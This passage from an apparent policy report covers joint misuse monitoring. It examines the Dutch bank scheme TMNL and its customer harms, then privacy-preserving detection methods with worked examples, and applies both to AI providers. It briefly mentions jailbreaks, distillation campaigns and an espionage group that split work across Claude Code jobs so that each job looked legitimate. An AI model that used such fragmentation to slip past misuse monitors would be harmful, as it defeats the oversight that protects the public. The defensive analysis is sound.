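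TMNL was designed to limit what each participant learned. Banks sent it encrypted records of their business customers' payments, with codes in place of identifying details. TMNL combined the records and searched them, at first mostly with fixed rules about things like large cash deposits and frequent transfers to risky countries. When it found a suspicious chain of payments, it alerted every bank in the chain but told each one only about its own customers. Each bank then investigated alone and decided whether to file a report with the financial intelligence unit. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) adds that TMNL kept its central store encrypted and that people could view the data only once a suspicion arose. This protected customers from thieves and curious staff, but software still examined every customer's payments.

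The limits also made the system less useful. Ropes & Gray pointed out that a bank can't properly investigate an alert without knowing why the payment looks suspicious, but the explanation may reveal something about another bank's customer. The banks also planned not to tell TMNL what their investigations found, to comply with privacy law and avoid tipping off suspects, so TMNL would have struggled to learn which of its alerts were correct.

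The scheme also saved the banks little work. Dutch law did not let them outsource transaction monitoring, so each bank still ran its own system alongside TMNL, which required an investment of tens of millions of euros.

TMNL did produce some results. In i-aml's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes*, TMNL's chief executive, Norbert Siegers, said that some alerts had led banks to file reports and that law enforcement had then investigated further. The head of the Dutch financial intelligence unit praised the scheme in the same article. There was also technical progress. *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (Tariq and Hassani, 2023), a paper with a TMNL affiliation, notes that most detection models use one bank's data and look for known patterns. Its method searches for significant flows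 of money whatever shape the network takes.

### A scheme that started before its law

In December 2019 the Dutch government consulted on a bill that would allow banks to monitor transactions jointly. TMNL started without waiting for parliament and covered only business customers. That avoided part of the privacy problem because the GDPR protects people, not companies, though a self-employed person's payments are still personal data. TMNL could not cover private individuals or take over monitoring from the banks unless the bill became law.

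The Dutch data protection authority opposed the plan from the start. In March 2020, it advised the government not to proceed without resolving its objection that the measures' restrictions on data protection were disproportionate to their aim (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). According to Computable, the public learned of this advice only two and a half years later, around the time the cabinet approved the bill in October 2022.

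At a parliamentary round table in January 2023, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, called joint monitoring a "banking dragnet" and compared it to frisking every payment. It argued that the system would search everyone to find relatively few cases, since only a small percentage of payments have any link to laundering, and that nobody could rule out its later use for other purposes. It also warned that people whom banks classified as high-risk, rightly or wrongly, could become unable to get an account anywhere, with an expensive lawsuit as their only remedy. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, recommended dropping joint monitoring, as a member reminded the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024) lists the Dutch consumers' association among the critics as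 well.

Supporters answered that banks can detect more if they share data. Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a professor of anti-money-laundering compliance, said in PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024) that politicians had to choose between better detection and better privacy. But the authority's objection was about proportionality, and answering it required more than an anecdote about fruit importers. It required figures on how much laundering the joint search found that individual banks had missed.

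In September 2023, with a caretaker government in office, parliament put the bill on hold for the next cabinet. The EU was negotiating its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which ended up conflicting with the Dutch plan. An official comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, shows that the bill covered all customers' transactions except private individuals' transactions below €100. The regulation allows sharing only about customers with a higher risk, or about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether their risk is higher. The regulation is broader in other ways, since it includes businesses other than banks and lets participants share suspicious transaction reports if the financial intelligence unit agrees.

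Restricting joint monitoring to higher-risk customers protects most people, but it removes much of the reason for monitoring jointly. Suppose banks rate companies like the eight in the ring as higher-risk one time in five. A transfer enters the shared data if either company has that rating, so each transfer has a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of being included. On average, the data would contain about three of the eight transfers that complete the circle. Banks' ratings are also unreliable. In a Dutch central bank survey, many of the customers whom banks dropped over laundering risks in 2021 had a low or moderate risk rating.

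In April 2024 the Dutch finance minister told parliament in a letter, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2024), that none of the bill's four measures could remain in its current form once the regulation applied. He wanted to keep only a €3,000 limit on cash payments for goods and deal with joint monitoring later, along with the other EU rules. One reason was that the Netherlands had promised the EU the cash limit in its plan for pandemic recovery funds, and revising the whole bill could have delayed the limit and cost the country up to €600 million.

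The minister had also told the Tweede Kamer that TMNL could continue if it met all the regulation's requirements. In July 2024, the banks decided to wind it down. O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* reports that the banks considered TMNL's current model incompatible with the regulation and would explore a different one.

The regulation meant TMNL had to change, but its closure three years before the regulation applied is better explained by the missing Dutch law. Without that law, TMNL could not include private individuals or replace the banks' own monitoring, so the banks would have been paying for a duplicate system they would soon have to rebuild. The banks also faced a legal risk. Jurjan Geertsma, a lawyer interviewed by PONT Data&Privacy, warned that continuing unchanged could lead to unlawful processing and the unjustified exclusion of customers.

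TMNL's staff published little criticism of their own project. In *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, a paper on lessons learned, Siegers (2024) presents it as a successful implementation and calls for more machine learning, closer cooperation between banks and authorities, and rules that adapt as crime changes. The call for adaptable rules is understandable because the law TMNL needed was never enacted, but the company had also chosen to start without it.

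No joint system of the same scope has replaced TMNL. From July 2027, banks may form partnerships under Article 75 of the regulation and may also outsource transaction monitoring, according to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025). They will remain liable for the results and must themselves define what counts as suspicious. Outsourcing could end the duplication that made TMNL expensive, but it doesn't by itself allow a contractor to combine several banks' data.

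### Invidem, Singapore and Swift

Banks have also tried to share the work of verifying customers' identities. In a know-your-customer utility, a company submits its ownership records and identity documents once, and several banks use the same file. This exposes less information than pooling payment data does, and it saves honest customers from answering the same questions repeatedly.

Six large Nordic banks, including Nordea, Danske Bank and SEB, founded Invidem in 2019 for this purpose. RegTech Analyst's *Breaking the deadlock in AML collaboration* attributes Invidem's failure to disputes over governance, and says that Swift's transaction monitoring utility failed to attract participants. Each explanation is only one line long, and both come from Consilient, a company that sells a competing approach in which banks keep their data. Swift has since tested methods of that kind. In Singapore,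 banks and the regulator shelved a know-your-customer utility in 2018, reportedly because of its cost.

| Scheme | What it was meant to share | Reported reason for failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMNL | Business customers' payments, later everyone's | Conflict with EU law | Strong: ministers' letters and a comparison of the legal texts |
| Invidem | Identity and ownership records | Disputes over governance | Weak: one line from a competitor |
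| Singapore utility | Identity checks | Cost | Weak: second-hand reports |
| Swift utility | Monitoring of transactions | Too few participants | Weak: one line from a competitor |

### Which causes mattered

The lack of a firm legal basis is the best-documented cause, and it was probably decisive for TMNL. It is less likely to explain why the know-your-customer utilities collapsed, because a company can agree to let several banks use its documents.

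Governance may have been decisive for Invidem, though one line is weak evidence. Each bank does have a reason to insist on its own standards, because if a shared file contains a mistake and a criminal gets an account, the bank that relied on the file still answers to its regulator. A utility that satisfies the strictest member then costs the others more. The Dutch bill would have required banks to record how they divided responsibility and liability, so its drafters evidently expected disputes.

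Unequal benefits could explain why large banks hesitate to join such schemes. Suppose one bank holds 60% of a country's accounts and another holds 10%, and customers make payments to accounts at random. A payment from the small bank has a 60% chance of going to the large bank, while a payment from the large bank has a 10% chance of going to the small one. The small bank therefore learns six times as much per payment from pooling data. If the large bank also pays most of the bill, it may well refuse to join. This could explain Swift's difficulty in finding participants, but so could doubts about cost or legality.

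Cost seems to have been decisive in Singapore and to have contributed to TMNL's closure. RegTech Analyst lists incompatible computer systems among the general barriers to cooperation, but little suggests that they ended any of these four schemes. TMNL managed to combine payment data from five banks, though payment data has a fairly standard form.

### What monitoring did to customers

TMNL's critics feared that shared suspicions would exclude people from banking. No public figures show how many customers lost accounts because of its alerts, but there is good evidence of what Dutch banks were already doing on their own. *From recovery to balance*, a 2022 report by De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, includes a survey of the four largest retail banks. Because of money-laundering or terrorist-financing risks, these banks ended their relationship with 7,700 customers in 2021, roughly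 twice as many as in 2016, and turned away about 7,000 applicants. They restricted services for about 45,000 more, for example by limiting the use of cash, so a count of closed accounts alone would miss most of the people affected.

The central bank found no sign that banks were excluding whole categories of customers. The 7,700 customers came from many sectors and made up 0.02% of private and 0.17% of business customers. But banks dropped 0.42% of their customers in road haulage, compared with 0.13% in construction. Charities and religious and political organisations were also among the groups that banks most often dropped or restricted.

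The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *Anti-money laundering checks serious consequences for citizens unknown benefits* (2026) that banks questioned mosques about transactions that involved neither cash nor foreign transfers, while the Catholic and Protestant churches it interviewed did not report such questions. Former politicians and judges, whom the law treats as a risk, also faced frequent checks. Most restaurants and similar businesses did not, although their sector has a high risk of money laundering.

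The audit's full Dutch text, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), illustrates this with cases based on real ones but fictionalized to protect the people involved. A mosque's volunteer board misses a deadline for answering the bank's questions. The bank blocks the account for a month, and board members pay the staff with their own money. A church with Venezuelan roots needs 18 months to open an account and learns the reason only because a bank employee accidentally reveals it. A bank suspects that a woman is a victim of sexual exploitation, reports her transactions and closes her account.

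The auditors also examined 217 reports of suspected laundering and found that 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far more than the share of Dutch residents with a migration background. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 68%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The auditors consider this a possible sign of discrimination but not proof, because factors such as sanctions lists or labour exploitation could account for part of the difference.

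Much of this behaviour is defensive. A bank that misses a launderer risks a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, while a bank that reports an innocent customer risks almost nothing. After the settlements with ING and ABN Amro, banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from about 23,000 in 2017 to 263,000 in 2021 and more than 530,000 in 2024. The financial intelligence unit classified 47,325 bank transactions as suspicious in 2021, about 18% of the number reported that year. By June 2024 the figure was 8%, according to the conference slides *Keynote RCJC* (2024). According to the same slides, 90 to 95% of banks' internal alerts are false positives. If banks report every remaining alert, 1,000 alerts would lead to 50 to 100 reports, of which the unit would classify only four to eight as suspicious.

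Customers can do little to correct a mistake. Banks cannot tell them everything because reports are secret, and some banks give no reason even when they refuse an account. Going to court is expensive, but the central bank noted that customers who sue to keep their accounts win relatively often, which suggests that a fair number of closures are unjustified. The campaign group Privacy First wants a financial ombudsman to handle such complaints, according to Statewatch's *More profiling and surveillance under new EU anti-money laundering rules*.

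Sharing could make these errors much worse. If each of five banks wrongly turns away a particular customer 10% of the time, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000, but it rises to one in ten if they all automatically follow a shared warning that is wrong 10% of the time. Under TMNL, each bank had to investigate and decide for itself, which guarded against this, but a bank that fears fines will not easily ignore an alert.

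Banks reply that the law compels them to ask intrusive questions, and that they fear their supervisor will call them to account if they ask too few. Their own association, NVB, acknowledges in *NextGen poortwachters* that the checks bother too many ordinary customers and lead to too few arrests and confiscations. The central bank has urged banks since 2022 to concentrate on serious risks, but the Court of Audit saw little of that change in the central bank's supervision up to 2024.

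Finance minister Heinen responded to the audit in April 2026 in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Heinen, 2026). He agreed that the system could have worked better in those years and called discrimination unacceptable. The government now aims to reduce the burden on honest customers as well as obstruct criminals. Heinen rejected the complaint that Dutch supervision is unusually strict, because each requirement that firms complained about had turned out to be European. He also said that banks were mainly responsible for keeping checks proportionate. Banks blame the rules and their supervisor, so a customer with a blocked account may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

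### What would carry over to AI providers

AI providers would face a more severe version of TMNL's legal problem. TMNL at least had a bill before parliament and ministers who supported it. Providers that pooled their users' conversations or metadata in Europe would have to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, and the Dutch authority's objection to searching everyone would apply more strongly to conversations than to payments. A law that allowed sharing only about users already under suspicion would leave the same gap as the EU regulation, because misuse split between providers often raises no suspicion.

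AI providers would probably also benefit unequally from a joint scheme. Distillation campaigns mostly target the strongest models, so the leading companies have the most to gain from sharing information about these campaigns. For other kinds of misuse, a small provider might receive many useful warnings and have few to offer. Incompatible data would be a bigger obstacle than it was for banks. Every bank records a payment's amount, date and two accounts, but AI providers log different things, define misuse differently and keep no content for some customers.

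Banks and AI providers differ most clearly in their duty to monitor. Dutch banks had to look for money launderers whether or not TMNL existed, and they created it under threat of large fines. AI providers mostly have no general duty to look for misuse, so a company can leave a joint scheme as soon as it becomes expensive or embarrassing. A scheme among AI providers could therefore collapse more easily than TMNL did, even if it had a sound legal basis.

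Because AI providers have no legal duty to monitor, their users also avoid some of the harm that bank customers have suffered. A provider has less reason to report thousands of doubtful cases if no regulator will fine it for missing one. But lawsuits such as British Columbia's against OpenAI can create similar pressure. A legal duty to monitor would add to that pressure, and the Dutch figures suggest that the total number of reports would then grow faster than the number of useful ones.

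Losing a chatbot account is usually less serious than losing a bank account, without which it is hard to receive wages or pay rent. But a Dutch bank customer can turn to courts that recognise banking as an essential service, and public auditors have examined how the whole system treats people like them. Someone banned by several AI providers because of the same mistaken warning would have no comparable court protection or public audit.

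## Detecting patterns across firms without pooling the data

TMNL had to collect its members' payment records in one place before it could search them. With privacy-enhancing technologies, firms can keep their own records and still calculate a joint result. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* distinguishes three problems these methods can solve: finding entries that two lists share, finding a pattern that spans several institutions, and training a shared model. A firm that picks a tool designed for a different problem may protect its users' privacy but miss the campaign it is looking for.

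### Training a shared detector

In federated learning, a server sends the same model to several organisations. Each one trains it on its own data and returns the changed weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model scores an input. The server averages the weights, sends out the result, and repeats the process. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) credits the standard averaging method to McMahan and colleagues. It gives more influence to participants with more data:

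*w* = Σₖ (*nₖ* / *n*) *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is participant *k*'s weight after training, *nₖ* is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total for all participants.

Suppose three AI providers are training a detector for fraudulent accounts, and one of its weights sets how strongly a device shared between accounts counts as evidence. After a round of training, provider A gets 0.8 for this weight from 600,000 examples, B gets 0.5 from 300,000, and C gets −0.1 from 100,000. A server averages the three values in proportion to the number of examples, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.62, and all three providers start the next round from that value. A real model has thousands or billions of weights, and the server averages each of them in the same way.

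The server needs only the sum, so the providers can hide their individual contributions with secure aggregation. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. In this example, each provider first multiplies its weight by its number of examples, counted in hundreds of thousands.

| Provider | Private value | Masks | Value sent to the server |
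|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | + 25 − 13 | 16.8 |
| B | 1.5 | − 25 + 8 | −15.5 |
| C | −0.1 | + 13 − 8 | 4.9 |
| Total | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |

The server divides 6.2 by 10 and gets 0.62, the same average as before, without learning what any provider contributed. Real protocols draw masks from such a large range that the masked values look random. They also need a way to recover when a provider drops out during a round, because its masks would no longer cancel.

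### Matching two lists

Private set intersection lets two firms find out which entries their lists have in common. Comparing hashes of the entries would be simpler, but it can expose the rest of each list. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length code. Nobody can feasibly run a good one backwards, but anyone can hash guesses and check for matches. The older IPv4 format has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, network addresses, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could try all of them in about 4.3 seconds and identify every IPv4 address on the other firm's list.

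Hashed payment card numbers are no safer. The first eight of a card's 16 digits can identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves only 10 million possible numbers for each issuer code. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from guessing the numbers, but both firms need the key to compare their lists, so either could still guess the other's entries. Hashing is still popular. IT Finanzmagazin's *Föderierter Signalaustausch* (2026) describes a proposed exchange of fraud signals that uses local nodes, hashed identifiers and a shared hub.

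The double-exponent protocol prevents this guessing by using two secrets, one held by each firm. The firms first agree on a hash function *H* and a large prime *p*, and do all calculations as remainders after division by *p*.

1. Firm A calculates *H*(*x*) for each entry *x* on its list, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the results to firm B.
2. Firm B does the same with its own list and its own secret power *b*.
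3. Each firm raises the values it received to its own secret power, and they compare the results.

An entry on both lists ends up with the same value whichever power is applied first, because (*H*(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (*H*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ. The table shows this for *p* = 47, *a* = 5 and *b* = 7. Firm A has cards 1 and 2, and firm B has cards 2 and 3.

| Card | Firm | *H*(*x*) | After the firm's own power | After both powers |
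|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 32 | 7 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 25 | 12 |
| 3 | B | 6 | 4 | 37 |

Only the value 12 appears on both final lists. Firm B would need to know *a* to check whether the 32 it received stands for a particular card. It could find *a* by trying every possible value when *p* is 47, but not when *p* has hundreds of digits.

With this method, the provider in Dublin could check its 12 suspicious payment cards against a rival's records. The rival would learn only about cards it already had on file. Either firm could still cheat by putting guesses on its list, and a firm that entered all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses would learn every IPv4 address the other firm held. Participants therefore have to limit list lengths or demand evidence that the entries are genuine.

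### Adding up counts

Both methods above can form part of secure multiparty computation, a broader family of protocols in which several parties calculate an agreed function of their data and learn only the output. One of the simplest such functions is a sum. If an actor sends 40 suspicious requests to each of three providers, and each provider investigates only after 100 such requests, none of them will investigate, even though the total is 120.

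To add the counts privately, each provider splits its count of 40 into three random shares whose sum ends in 040. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two providers.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count of 40 | 310 | 905 | 825 |
| B's count of 40 | 662 | 118 | 260 |
| C's count of 40 | 047 | 530 | 463 |
| Total, last three digits | 019 | 553 | 548 |

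The providers publish only the column totals. These add up to 1,120, and the last three digits give 120. A single share reveals nothing about a provider's count, because the other two shares could bring the total to any number.

Provider A can still subtract its own 40 from the published sum and learn that the other two counted 80 between them. If A and B work together, they can calculate C's count exactly. With more messages and more computing, the providers can instead compare the total with 100 without revealing it, and learn only that the actor is above the threshold.

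These methods work only if the providers know which counts belong to the same actor. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* therefore proposes that institutions first match their records privately, then compute on the matched data while it is still encrypted or divided into shares.

### Why a better detector does not link accounts

Federated learning has two main forms, horizontal and vertical (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, *HybridFL*, 2026). In the horizontal form, participants have different customers but record the same kinds of data about them. After training, each participant runs the model alone. In the vertical form, participants hold different facts about the same customers, so they have to match their records and cooperate each time they score a customer.

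A horizontal model might help the three providers recognise suspicious requests more accurately, but each provider would still count only 40. They could lower their threshold to 40, but that would also flag everyone else with 40 suspicious requests. They need to match the accounts and add the counts to discover that one actor has made 120. Federated learning on separate customer lists gives all participants a better detector, but it doesn't reveal that they have a customer in common.

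*Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It divides an artificial payment network among 4 to 32 groups of banks and trains models that judge each payment partly by the payments around it. It grades the models with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the laundering and most of its flags are correct.

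When the groups averaged their models but ignored payments to other groups, the score approached zero as the number of groups increased. Keeping those payments raised the median score by 0.275 with four groups, and still helped with 32. This required no extra data sharing, because both banks already record every payment between them. The models improved further when banks told each other how many payments each outside account had received and sent. With these two numbers, the models often matched or beat one trained on all the data in one place.

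AI providers don't have this advantage, because a prompt sent to Claude leaves no record at OpenAI, whereas a transfer between two banks leaves a record at both. The closest equivalent is text passed from one company's model to another's. When Zhipu had Claude grade another American model's answers, both companies processed the same answers and could in principle have matched them if both had kept the text. Most projects divided among providers leave no such overlap, so the providers have to rely on shared account details.

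### What the financial pilots found

#### Swift

Swift began its trials with 10 institutions, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank, and had 13 when it reported results in September 2025. The trials tested both kinds of tool. In one trial, banks checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time, which is a matching problem. Swift (2025) gives no measurements for that trial.

In the other trial, banks used federated learning to detect unusual payments. Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud* explains that each institution trained the model locally and sent only what the model had learned to a central server managed by Swift. The trial used ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement doesn't mention false positives or what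 share of the frauds either model found, so the improvement could have been from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. No results from it seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

#### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, compared several ways of cooperating against money laundering in a project that finished its first phase in 2023. The project used an artificial dataset, described in BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, that covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts. The baseline, an institution that searched only its own data with fixed rules, found at most 25% of the launderers.

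| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false positives than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One protected pool across all countries | About 75% | Up to 80% |
| Protected national pools, linked by federated learning | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Protected national pools only | About 60% | Similar to the other pools |
| Federated learning only, no pool | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

BIS's *Project Aurora* reports that cooperation could find up to three times as many launderers. That figure compares machine learning on every institution's data with fixed rules on one institution's data, so it also includes the effect of changing methods. Switching to machine learning cut false positives by about 40% even when each institution worked alone. Federated learning without pooled data achieved the same 40%, so it apparently didn't further reduce the number of innocent customers flagged. BIS also found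 that federated learning improved each institution's own detection but might miss the links between launderers, which agrees with the later experiment by Losavio and colleagues.

Disguising the pooled data to protect it reduced the share of launderers the best model found across borders from about 80% to 75%. BIS launched a second phase in July 2025 to work towards real-world tests. It asked for examples of these technologies in use and planned a workshop in Stockholm that October.

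#### The US-UK prize challenge

In 2022 and 2023, the American and British governments held a competition for privacy-preserving federated learning, with $1.6 million in combined prizes. Some teams built systems and others attacked them. The financial-crime track used artificial transactions created by Swift. The accompanying bank data was based on data from BNY Mellon and Deutsche Bank, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

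A team from Rutgers University won the American track. It extracted features from the banks' account data, encoded them to protect privacy, and added them to the payment network's records. According to NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*, the team reported about the same accuracy as centralised training. Khan and colleagues later combined the vertical and horizontal approaches on Swift's challenge data, using ten banks and 810,563 transactions, and also reported results comparable to a centralised model. The competition produced working prototypes, some open source, but not a service that banks use.

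#### Tests in 2026

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed recent tests, carried out by NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo. The test used five simulated banks, each with 200,000 artificial transactions and a different mixture of fraud. Models trained on a single bank's data had an average F1 score of 0.643. Federated learning raised it to 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the data together.

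Most of the gain came from learning about other banks' frauds. After federated training, banks scored above 0.94 on types of fraud absent from their own training data. An AI provider could similarly learn to recognise a method of abuse before anyone used it on its own platform. But the artificial frauds followed simple rules about things like location and account age, and the test did not measure whether banks could tell that frauds at two of them belonged to the same scheme.

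Real data is rare in this research. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) used 284,807 real card payments made by Europeans in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. However, it simulated its ten banks on one machine by dividing up a single dataset.

#### Dutch multiparty computation

Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO have worked with banks on a way to pass risk scores along payments between banks. An account's score rises if it receives money from risky accounts, and the banks calculate the scores jointly without showing each other their transactions. Unlike ordinary federated learning, this method follows the payments that link accounts at different banks.

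The Dutch company Roseman Labs and the Frankfurt company Spotixx are working together to extend a multiparty-computation platform for banks. IT Finanzmagazin's *Eurostars-Förderung* (2026) reports that the two-year, publicly funded project started on 1 October 2026. It is too early for results, but the proposed uses include identifying and blocking suspicious accounts at several banks, and using other banks' information to clear customers whom one bank wrongly suspects.

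| Project | Data | Baseline | In production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, 2025 | Artificial | Model trained at one institution | No; test on real data planned |
| Aurora, 2023 | Artificial | Fixed rules at one institution | No; second phase began in 2025 |
| US-UK challenge, 2022–2023 | Artificial, partly based on real bank data | Centralised training, for the American winner | No; prototypes |
| Roth and colleagues, 2026 | Artificial | Models trained at one bank | No; proof of concept |
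| Losavio and colleagues, 2026 | Artificial | Federated learning without links between groups | No; experiment |
| Spotixx and Roseman Labs, from 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Development project |

Progress has been slower than some people in the industry expected. After a French regulator tested 12 such tools in 2022, the consultant Mark Davies predicted in WatersTechnology's *Privacy-enhancing tech and data pooling* that banks could adopt them within two to three years. Germany's safeAML is in use, but it relies on a state-owned trustee and covers transactions that are already suspicious. The other pilots show that the methods work on artificial data under controlled conditions, but not how many real criminals they would catch or how many innocent customers they would flag.

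### What still leaks or breaks

Federated learning leaves the original records with each provider, but the model updates that providers share can reveal them. In the simplest case, a provider trains a linear model on a single record with features *x*₁, *x*₂, …. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. If its prediction is wrong by an amount *e*, the standard training rule changes the constant in proportion to *e* and the weight for *xᵢ* in proportion to *e* × *xᵢ*. Anyone who sees the update can divide the second change by the first to get *xᵢ* exactly. Larger batches and more complex models make this harder but not always impossible. BIS recommends secure aggregation or multiparty computation to reduce the risk.

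A finished system can leak information even if the updates are hidden. In the US-UK challenge, a team from ETH Zurich attacked the financial systems and exposed the flags that banks had attached to accounts, with near-perfect accuracy. Another attacker, Anthony Cardillo, considered the cryptographic methods "rock-solid" and searched the code for small mistakes in how teams had used them. AI providers would need the same kind of testing, because a mathematical proof of security doesn't rule out programming errors.

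A dishonest participant can also poison the shared model. In the earlier example, A and B together contribute 0.63 to the average weight. If C sends −6.3 instead of −0.1, its 10% share cancels their contribution and the detector stops treating a shared device as evidence. A server that could see the individual weights would notice such an extreme value, but secure aggregation masks them to protect participants' privacy and reveals only the sum. A protocol could require proof that each update lies within a normal range, but that requires more computation and doesn't stop small, persistent distortions. Roth and colleagues assumed that all participants were honest.

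Even honest participants may label the same behaviour differently. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) reports that the American payments industry has plenty of fraud data but disagrees about what it means, and that a standards committee, X9, has set up a forum on the problem. AI providers would have more trouble agreeing, because misuse is harder to define than a stolen payment. If one provider labels all requests for attack code as misuse and another permits them for security testers, averaging their detection models produces a detector that follows neither provider's rules.

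Matching fails when an actor gives each provider different details. Suppose the actor with 40 requests at each of three providers has a 60% chance of using its usual card at each one, and otherwise uses a new card. All three accounts would match only about 22% of the time (0.6³). Exactly two would match 43% of the time, but their combined 80 requests would still be below the threshold of 100. Exact matching can also miss the same address written in two ways, so the firms have to agree on formats first. Looser matching would find more real links but would also link accounts that belong to different people.

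The computing resources needed depend on the calculation. BIS wanted to search all its data with homomorphic encryption, which lets software calculate with encrypted values. It gave up because the encrypted transactions were too large even for a test setup with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. Matching lists takes far less computing. At an assumed 10,000 exponentiations per second, one processor core would need about 33 minutes to do one firm's share of matching two lists of 10 million entries each. Comparing the meaning of millions of prompts under encryption would take far more computing than matching lists.

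Simple numbers may also be easier to protect than detailed ones. In separate simulations, Losavio and colleagues used differential privacy to add noise to what banks shared. Transaction counts kept nearly all of their benefit even with strong protection, while the models' more detailed summaries lost their advantage before the protection became strong.

Data protection law still applies when firms use these technologies. BIS notes that encrypted personal data may be pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because someone with the key can link it to a person. A match is also personal data, as a shared card code would be, so a provider needs a legal basis for the search and for using the result.

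One possible solution is to separate the search for suspicious patterns from the investigation of customers. In 2020, the technology company FutureFlow worked with the UK's data protection regulator on a system in which banks submit disguised transaction data in bulk, with legitimate interests as their legal basis. If the software finds something suspicious and the banks confirm it, they can use a separate legal basis to investigate those customers. But the Dutch authority's objection to TMNL might still apply, since the software would search everyone's transactions.

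### What AI providers could compute today

There seems to be no published trial of AI providers using any of these methods to search for misuse. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* identifies two main uses of these technologies in AI: improving models with confidential data, and creating or sharing models confidentially. Neither involves finding a user who divides a harmful project among several companies. In the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described earlier, people exchanged findings, usually after an investigation.

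Providers could start by matching payment identifiers from accounts they have already banned for serious misuse. These lists are short, matching them takes little computing power, and a match gives a reviewer a specific reason to look at an account. Software is also available. In 2019, Google released Private Join and Compute, an open-source tool that privately matches two lists and adds up numbers attached to the shared entries.

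Providers could also train a shared detector for something they all experience, such as distillation or bulk registration of fraudulent accounts. It would be most useful to small providers that have seen few examples. Providers would first have to agree on labels, and traffic under zero data retention would contribute little because they keep no text from it to train on. The detector might recognise Alibaba's accounts at each provider, but it wouldn't show that the same laboratory was behind them.

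Finding misuse that no single provider suspects is harder, and the lists that providers compare determine how many innocent people the search exposes. The figures in the next table are for two hypothetical providers with 10 million customers each, including 3 million they share.

| Lists compared | What the providers could find | What they would learn about innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts at both | Actors whom both already suspect | Little, apart from false positives at both |
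| Flagged accounts at one, all accounts at the other | Actors whom one suspects | Which of the second provider's customers the first has wrongly flagged |
| All accounts at both | Everyone who uses both | The identities of 3 million shared customers |
| All accounts at both, revealing only totals above a threshold | Actors who are suspicious only in total | The identities of those who exceed the threshold |

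The last arrangement fits coordinated misuse best. The providers would match accounts and add their counts without revealing either, then disclose only the accounts whose total exceeds 100. Private Join and Compute doesn't produce a total for each account, only one for all matching entries. The arrangement needs much more computing than ordinary matching because the matches have to stay hidden until the totals have been compared with 100. Providers could reduce the computing by including only accounts with at least one suspicious request.

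Even this calculation depends on what each provider counts. A classifier might have given the espionage group that used Claude Code a count close to zero, because each job looked legitimate. Adding similar counts from three providers would not have exposed the group. Providers could instead add up weaker signals, such as low suspicion scores, but an honest security tester who uses several models every day would also get a high total. A reviewer at one of the companies would then have to read enough of the tester's work to distinguish it from an attack.

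## Setting up an exchange between AI firms

Private matching lets two providers find out that they share a customer. They still have to agree on who may add entries to the list, what the other provider may do after a match, and how someone gets off the list. The only institution AI providers have for this so far is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation.

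### What the Frontier Model Forum exchanges

In March 2025 all the forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, which can include suspected actors and technical indicators
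- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking

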